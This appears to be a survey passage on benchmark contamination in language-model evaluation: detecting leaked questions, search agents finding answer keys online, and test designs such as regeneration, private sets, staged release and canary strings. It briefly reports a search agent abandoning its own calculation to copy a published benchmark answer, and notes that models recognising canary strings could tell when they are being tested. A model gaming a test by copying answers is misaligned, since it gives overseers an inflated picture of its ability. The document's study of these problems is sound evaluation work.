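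A detection method with an AUROC of 0.7 isn't accurate enough to identify which questions leaked into the training data. It might catch 30% of the leaked questions while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. If 100 questions in a set of 1,000 had leaked, it would flag 30 of those and 90 of the rest, so three quarters of the flagged questions would be ones that had not leaked.

Comparing whole groups of questions is more promising. Even an AUROC of 0.56 over 200 leaked and 200 unleaked questions would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. But this requires questions of the same kind that the model certainly hasn't seen, and a benchmark has none if its makers published every question.

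### Fresh and reworded questions

Contamination matters mainly because it raises scores, so testers can look for that effect by writing new questions in the same way as the old ones and giving both sets to the model. If the model does much better on the old set, the old questions may have leaked into its training data. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) cites GSM1k, a set of new maths problems modelled on the older GSM8K, as evidence of contamination in a wide range of model families.

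In a factuality test, the new questions have to be about facts that the model had the same opportunity to learn as those in the original questions. A model will do worse on last month's news than on last year's because it doesn't know what happened. New questions about old Wikipedia pages, such as those HalluLens generates for each evaluation, make a better comparison.

Rewording the old questions is easier, and it keeps the facts the same. *PaCoST* (2024) compares a model's confidence on original and reworded questions, then tests whether the difference is statistically significant. It sampled 400 questions from each of six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, and found signs of contamination in at least one model for every benchmark. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* measured accuracy instead. Six models scored an average of 7.0 points lower on 100 MMLU questions when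 these were reworded to refer to things indirectly. The drop was 19.8 points in both law and ethics, but because the 100 questions were spread over six subjects, a drop of that size is only three or four questions in each.

Rewording a question to use an indirect reference makes it harder. "Where was the physicist who formulated special relativity born?" requires a model to identify Einstein before it can recall Ulm, so some models would do worse on it even if the original question had not leaked. One control is to reword some unleaked questions in the same way. If accuracy fell by 7 points on the suspected questions and by 5 on the unleaked ones, the leak would account for only 2 of the 7 points.

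Rewording a test can also lower the scores of models that never trained on it. Models can guess some of TruthfulQA's answers by comparing the options, and new options could remove that advantage.

The comparison can also miss a leak. If the training data included reworded versions of the questions, the model may do equally well on the original wording and the tester's new wording. New questions about other facts would still reveal the leak, because the model would do worse on them.

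### Asking without the source

For a grounded test, the most useful check is to remove the document and ask the question again. Monteiro and colleagues did this with RepLiQA and TriviaQA, and only the RepLiQA scores fell sharply. A model that still answers correctly may have learned the document, the question or the same fact from another website. The check can't distinguish between these, but in each case the item no longer shows whether the model reads its source.

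Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right with the documents and 70 right without them. At most 30 of the questions then test whether it uses the documents. If it got the same 70 right again with the documents, it answered only 20 of the other 30 correctly, so its score on the questions that require reading is 67%. Requiring an answer to every question in the run without documents prevents refusals from concealing what the model already knows.

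The same check has to be interpreted differently when the documents have been altered to contain false claims. A model that knows the true fact should give it without the document, so a high score on true answers is no cause for concern. Giving the altered document's false answer is a warning sign. If a model explains, without seeing the passage, that branches float because wood is magnetic, it has almost certainly trained on FaithEval or something derived from it. The check doesn't work for unanswerable questions, because a model without a document can reasonably reply that the information is missing.

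Removing the source can also underestimate how much a model has memorized. A model may recall a document only when the prompt contains part of it, much as a person may recall a poem only after hearing the first line. Testers could check for this by supplying the title and first paragraph but leaving out the passage with the answer.

The same check works for agents that search the web. BrowseComp is a benchmark of hard-to-find facts that an agent is supposed to look up. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, a report on the study *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of its questions correctly without any search tools. Kimi K2.6 scored 62% on a Chinese version. These models may have learned the underlying facts or the benchmark's questions and answers, and the check doesn't distinguish between the two. In either case, a large part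 of their score doesn't measure how well they search.

### Answers found by searching

An agent with web access can find a test's answers during the test even if they weren't in its training data. Han and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, call this *search-time contamination*. They tested three search agents from Perplexity on SimpleQA, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts. They logged every page the agents retrieved and checked those pages for copies of the benchmarks hosted on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets.

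The agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0% to 1.2% of those in SimpleQA, and 1.9% to 4.2% of those in GPQA. In some cases an agent wrote in its reasoning that it had found the answer in a dataset, and one agent dropped its own calculation and used the published answer.

On Humanity's Last Exam, two of the agents were at least 10 percentage points more accurate on these questions than on the rest. Those questions might just have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the agents on them again. Accuracy fell by about 15 points, which confirms that the copies had helped. Because only 3.4% of the questions were affected, this changes the total score by only about half a point, but the scores of leading models on this benchmark can differ by that little.

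Blocking one website doesn't remove all the copies of a benchmark's questions. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell again. Some of the later pages probably discussed or copied the questions, but others may have been ordinary articles with useful information. When an agent takes SimpleQA with search switched on, a date limit can exclude legitimate sources, such as an encyclopedia article that states the fact, along with copies of the answer key.

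In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked beyond dataset websites and distinguished search results that lead to benchmark-related sites, pages with the wording or context of the question, and pages with both the question and its answer. They tested Alibaba's agent Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. It opened a page with the answer for about 24% of the questions in one set, MedMCQA, and for under 8% in each of the other five. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled separately from MedQA, another of the six sets.

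Wang, Zhang and colleagues put the resulting inflation at up to 4% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on those where no benchmark-related site appeared in its search results (20.8%). But they detected a page with the answer for only three questions, which could raise the score by at most 2 points. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did better on the questions where no such site appeared, perhaps because it searches longer on hard questions and so finds more benchmark pages. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by blocking the pages and asking the same questions again.

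Contamination through search can also grow after a benchmark's release, because researchers who publish an agent's logs may put the questions and answers on another website. Chen et al. (2026) point out that a benchmark can become easier or harder as web pages appear, change and disappear. Two agents that took the same test a year apart may therefore have had different evidence available.

### What a clean result means

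The more leaks a check can detect, the more a negative result lowers the chance that a benchmark leaked into the training data. Suppose a tester puts that chance at 50% before running a check. If the check detects 20% of leaks and wrongly flags 5% of clean benchmarks, a negative result lowers the chance to 46%. If it instead detects 99% of leaks, a negative result lowers the chance to 1%.

Testers can estimate a check's detection rate by planting test items in a model's training data, as Oren and colleagues did. Their results suggest that if the order test finds nothing in a similar model, that model probably didn't see many exact copies of the benchmark in its published order. The same result is only weak evidence against exposure to a single copy, a reworded copy or the source documents. A detection rate may not apply to other tests or models, and outsiders can't plant items in a commercial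 model's training data to measure the rate there. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers mostly validated these checks on benchmarks older than those developers use for the latest models.

In a factuality test, a model that does equally well on old questions and on new ones about similar facts probably gained little from any old questions in its training data. In a faithfulness test, a model that repeatedly fails when the document is removed probably didn't get its score from memory alone. Both conclusions apply only to the model tested, because a later model may have trained on the published questions.

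## How can a test be built so that leakage does less harm?

Test-makers can limit how much a leak reveals, even though they can't control what developers train on. The table compares the main ways to do this.

| Design | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generate new questions for each evaluation | Individual questions and answers | Nobody checks every question, and developers can train on the generator's output |
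| Keep part of the test private | The private questions and documents | Outsiders can't look for mistakes in them |
| Use only material from after the models' training cut-off | Grounded tests, until newer models train on the material | The makers have to keep replacing it |
| Release documents in stages | The batches not yet published | The makers pay for every batch in advance and eventually run out |
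| Mark files with a canary string, a unique text that lets developers filter them out | Any file, if developers do filter it out | None to speak of, but copies without the string get through |

### Generating new questions

HalluLens's software writes new closed-book questions from Wikipedia for each evaluation, so there is no fixed set to leak. But a model's score could change just because it got an easier set. To measure this, Bang and colleagues ran the PreciseWikiQA task three times with 5,000 questions each time. Averaged over the 13 models, the standard deviation across runs was 0.64 percentage points for the refusal rate, 1.01 for the hallucination rate and 0.56 for the share of correct answers.

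These variations are small. Random sampling alone would make the share of correct answers vary by about 0.6 points for these models, so writing new questions apparently added almost nothing to that. The hallucination rate varied more because it covers only the questions a model attempts, and several models declined to answer more than half. LongWiki, which uses only 250 prompts, also varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.20 points for F1 and 1.85 for recall.

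The fixed difficulty bins keep the mix of famous and obscure subjects the same in every set. Suppose a model gets 60% of easy questions right and 20% of hard ones. It scores 40% on a set split evenly between them, but 36% on a set with 60% hard questions. A mix that uneven would almost never occur with 5,000 questions drawn at random from the same pages. The bins matter more for a small set like LongWiki's, and when the pages change. Bang and colleagues suggest that developers can switch to a version of Wikipedia that suits their training data. Without bins, a newer version with more obscure pages would make every model look worse.

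PreciseWikiQA can be gamed, although Bang and colleagues call it "ungameable". Its questions come from a known collection of Wikipedia pages, and the code that generates them is public. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a study of hallucination and attention patterns, describes using that code to generate questions with the same Llama model. A developer could do the same for every section of every page in the collection and train on the results. The model would then do well on any new set of test questions without knowing more about the rest of Wikipedia. To detect this, testers could write questions about equally well-known pages outside the collection and compare the scores.

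Regeneration also makes mistakes harder to correct. If 97.2% of the reference answers are right, as in the sample that people checked, each new set of 5,000 contains about 140 wrong answers. Researchers can find and correct the errors in a fixed test over the years, but a regenerated test has new ones each time.

### Can faithfulness tests be regenerated too?

Bang and colleagues generate fresh questions only for their closed-book tests. For faithfulness, they use existing benchmarks, including FaithEval, because they think a grounded test needs reference answers from people. Their concern is that a language model judging whether an answer fits a document may misread the document. They rate all of these existing benchmarks as less resistant to leaks than their own tasks.

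Judges do make such mistakes. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, the best judge listed for FaithBench was right 84.0% of the time, although FaithBench uses articles whose summaries automatic detectors had often disagreed about. The problem is not unique to faithfulness tests. Bang and colleagues accept a similar risk in LongWiki, where a language model judges claims against Wikipedia passages. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators only 76.8% of the time.

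Later work avoids the judge by writing the answers before the documents. Roig (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, describes a method called RIKER, developed at the company Kamiwaza AI. For a set of leases, it works as follows:

1. A program invents landlords, tenants, rents and dates and stores them in a database, along with the clauses that each lease contains or lacks.
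2. It fills in templates to turn the records into leases, varying the style, the standard wording and the order of the sections.
3. It generates questions and gets the answers from the database. Some answers need a calculation, such as the total rent a landlord receives in one month.
4. It compares the model's answers with the database, without a judge model.

Other questions ask about people who appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document lacks. The program can count any specific answer about a non-existent person as a fabrication.

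Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, applied this method to 35 models with publicly available weights. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the lowest fabrication rate was 1.19%. With 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested exceeded 10%. Fabrication needs a score separate from overall accuracy. In one comparison, two versions of Qwen3 had nearly the same overall accuracy, at 89.3% and 89.8%, but made up answers to 22.8% and 14.9% of the questions about things missing from the documents.

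A program can also generate a whole fictional world. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) creates characters with families, friends, jobs and hobbies, then generates a short article about each one. A logic program works out the answers to questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" PhantomWiki mainly tests reasoning and retrieval, so a wrong answer there isn't necessarily a hallucination. But it avoids a problem with altering real articles, where a change to one page can contradict another. For example, moving Mozart's birth to 2025 would contradict the statement in Beethoven's article that the two might have met in 1787.

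These methods answer the objection for short questions, where no language model has to write or judge anything, but not for summaries. If a model summarises a lease and adds that the tenant may keep a dog, someone or something has to notice the addition and recognise that the database doesn't support it. The database makes this check easier by listing every fact, but the checker still has to interpret the summary.

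Template-written documents are also stilted. A typical sentence in PhantomWiki is "The job of David is a farmer." Gong and colleagues tried having Llama 3.3 70B write the articles instead, but it introduced factual errors. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on the documents of an invented company, reports that without close guidance, the model writing them kept returning to a few themes and produced near-duplicates. Roig claims only that a system that can't find facts in RIKER's documents will also fail on real ones. A good score doesn't show that a system can handle a badly drafted contract.

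Regenerating test items protects grounded tests better than closed-book ones. New closed-book questions are still about the same world, so training on old questions can teach a model some of the new answers. RIKER can generate a lease with a rent of $2,000 for one evaluation and a similar lease with a rent of $3,100 for the next, so remembering the old answer doesn't help. A developer could still train a model on thousands of leases from the same templates, which would teach it where to find the rent in those leases but not necessarily in others.

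Protection from leakage depends on generating new documents. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) introduces the Book of Veyra, a fictional universe with 8,780 named solar systems, guilds and creatures, and argues that these names cannot appear in any model's training data. That argument does not hold for models trained after the text is published.

Tests that use invented documents also need a check for questions that a model can guess. For *FictionalQA* (2025), researchers had the model that wrote the documents answer each question with and without the relevant document, to identify the questions it couldn't answer without it. Another model might still guess some of those questions, so each tested model needs the same check.

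### Using material from after the cut-off

For a grounded test, test-makers can use real documents instead of invented ones, as long as they were published after a model's training data ends. If an article reports that a town elected a new mayor last week, the result isn't in any model's training data, so a model needs the article to answer.

Without the article, the question is unfair. Suppose one model's training data end in January and another's in September, and the election was in June. The second model could have learned the result, while the first can only guess or decline. A lower score for the first model would reflect its earlier cutoff rather than how well it learned or recalled its training data. Bang and colleagues therefore consider benchmarks that follow current events, such as FreshQA, unsuitable for measuring closed-book hallucination.

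Such questions can still test whether a model recognises that it doesn't know something. For the January model, declining would be the correct response, just as it is for an invented species. But the September model had a chance to learn the answer, so the tester would need a different marking scheme for each model and an accurate date for each one's training data. *The FACTS Leaderboard* describes a similar difficulty with FACTS Search, a test of how well models use a search engine. Because cut-off dates differ between models, its makers chose obscure subjects and questions that require several steps instead of relying on facts missing from training data.

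Recent articles also contain old facts. A report on a town's election may mention that the town lies on the Danube, which a model could already know, so questions should cover only the news itself. Once newer models have trained on the articles, the test needs new articles and questions, which must be as difficult as the old ones for scores to be comparable over time.

### Keeping questions private

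A private set can protect the same questions for longer. The table shows how the makers of FACTS and AA-Omniscience divided their tests.

| Test | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Parametric (closed-book) | 1,052 | 1,052 |
| FACTS Search | 890 | 994 |
| FACTS Grounding | 860 | 859 |
| AA-Omniscience, first version (closed-book) | 600 | 5,400 |

Jackson and colleagues published only 10% of AA-Omniscience because they feared that developers who trained on a large part of it would quickly make it useless. They chose the public questions so that models scored about the same on them as on the full set. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the full set, it may have been trained on them.

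Comparing public and private scores can reveal a leak only when the gap is fairly large. A model that gets half of the FACTS Parametric questions right could, by luck, score about 4 points higher on one half of the test than on the other. The main FACTS results also average the public and private scores, which hides the gap. If a leak raised a model's public score by 10 points, its overall score would rise by 5, and readers could not tell why. Publishing the two scores separately would let readers see the gap.

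If a test's questions are private, outsiders can't correct them. Haas and colleagues could find the repeated questions and wrong answers in SimpleQA because OpenAI had published all of it. Publishing a sample allows some of this checking. A random tenth of SimpleQA would have included about 12 of the 119 questions about Colombian municipalities, enough for a careful reader to notice the repetition. Outsiders could also have used the sample to estimate the share of faulty questions, but only OpenAI could have found and fixed those in the private part.

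Secrecy also requires trust in whoever keeps the questions. Google makes both FACTS and the two Gemini models that ranked first and second in the benchmark's published results. It also owns Kaggle, which runs all the evaluations. Outsiders can't verify that the Gemini developers didn't see the private questions, though these ties aren't evidence that they did.

Testing a commercial model exposes even private questions, because Kaggle has to send them to a service that runs the model, usually the developer's own. The developer could store the questions and train on them later. In a closed-book test, the developer would still have to find the answers, since the reference answers aren't sent. A grounded test's prompt also includes the document, which contains everything needed to work out the answer.

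Judge models create a further risk because they also receive the test material. GPT-5 is one of the two judges for FACTS Grounding, so the company running GPT-5 receives the private documents and requests even when the model being tested comes from another developer. Testers can avoid this by running an open judge model on their own computers. For the tested models, they can ask providers to agree not to keep the prompts, although testers would have little way to check that providers comply.

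### Releasing documents in stages

Staged release combines a private set with eventual publication. Suppose test-makers write 5,000 invented articles, divide them at random into five batches and publish one batch a year. Outsiders can check each batch for mistakes once it is published. Because the batches are random, they should be about equally difficult. If a model scores 85% on the published batches and 75% on the unpublished ones, it has probably trained on some of the published material.

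Holding back batches of test items for later release works for invented documents and for closed-book questions about facts that don't change. It doesn't work for news, because other websites will have reported the same events long before the makers release the batch. Testing a commercial model on an unpublished batch also exposes that batch early, so the makers may want to leave the last batches unused until they need them.

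### Canary strings

A canary string is a long, unique piece of text that test-makers put in their files so that developers can find those files in their training data and remove them. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, uses one. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that the method depends on developers knowing about the string and acting on it, so it can't stop anyone who wants to train on the test.

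The string can also reveal a leak it failed to prevent. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), which cites the publication *Latent Space*, OpenAI left BIG-bench out of GPT-4's results because the model had memorised the canary string. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on marked files, though it may instead have seen the string on a page about the benchmark. This check can also miss a model that trained on copies without the string.

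Copies without the string are easy to make. If the string appears only once at the top of a file, a blog post that quotes three questions won't include it. Test-makers can reduce this problem by putting the string next to every question and document. They should remove it from the prompts during the test, because a model that recognises the string would be able to identify the prompts as a test.

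### Secrecy and reproducibility

Other researchers need a test's questions to repeat it exactly, but developers who have the questions can train models on them. Regenerating the questions for each evaluation largely avoids this conflict because they need to stay secret only until that evaluation ends. The testers can then publish the questions, reference answers and model responses for others to check.

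Template-based tests make this especially easy. The program that generates the test bases all its random choices on a number called a random seed, so the same seed produces the same documents and questions. The testers can publish the program but keep the seed secret until they have finished. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) follows Roig's approach to test systems that may see only some of a company's documents. It lists exact scoring and the ability to regenerate scenarios among its reasons for using synthetic documents.

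Makers of a private test can offer a weaker guarantee, that they didn't change the questions after the evaluation. Before the evaluation, they can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. When they later release the questions, anyone can recalculate the code and check that it matches. A match doesn't show that the questions were good or that nobody saw them early.

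Publishing every question doesn't guarantee reproducibility either. TruthfulQA's questions are public, but Bang and colleagues point out that its original judge is no longer available because OpenAI retired the model behind it. PreciseWikiQA uses a Llama model with publicly available weights to write and grade its questions, so researchers can keep a copy and continue running it. They can't keep a copy of a commercial model they want to test, so if its developer withdraws it, nobody can run it on new questions, and later models can be compared only with its old scores.
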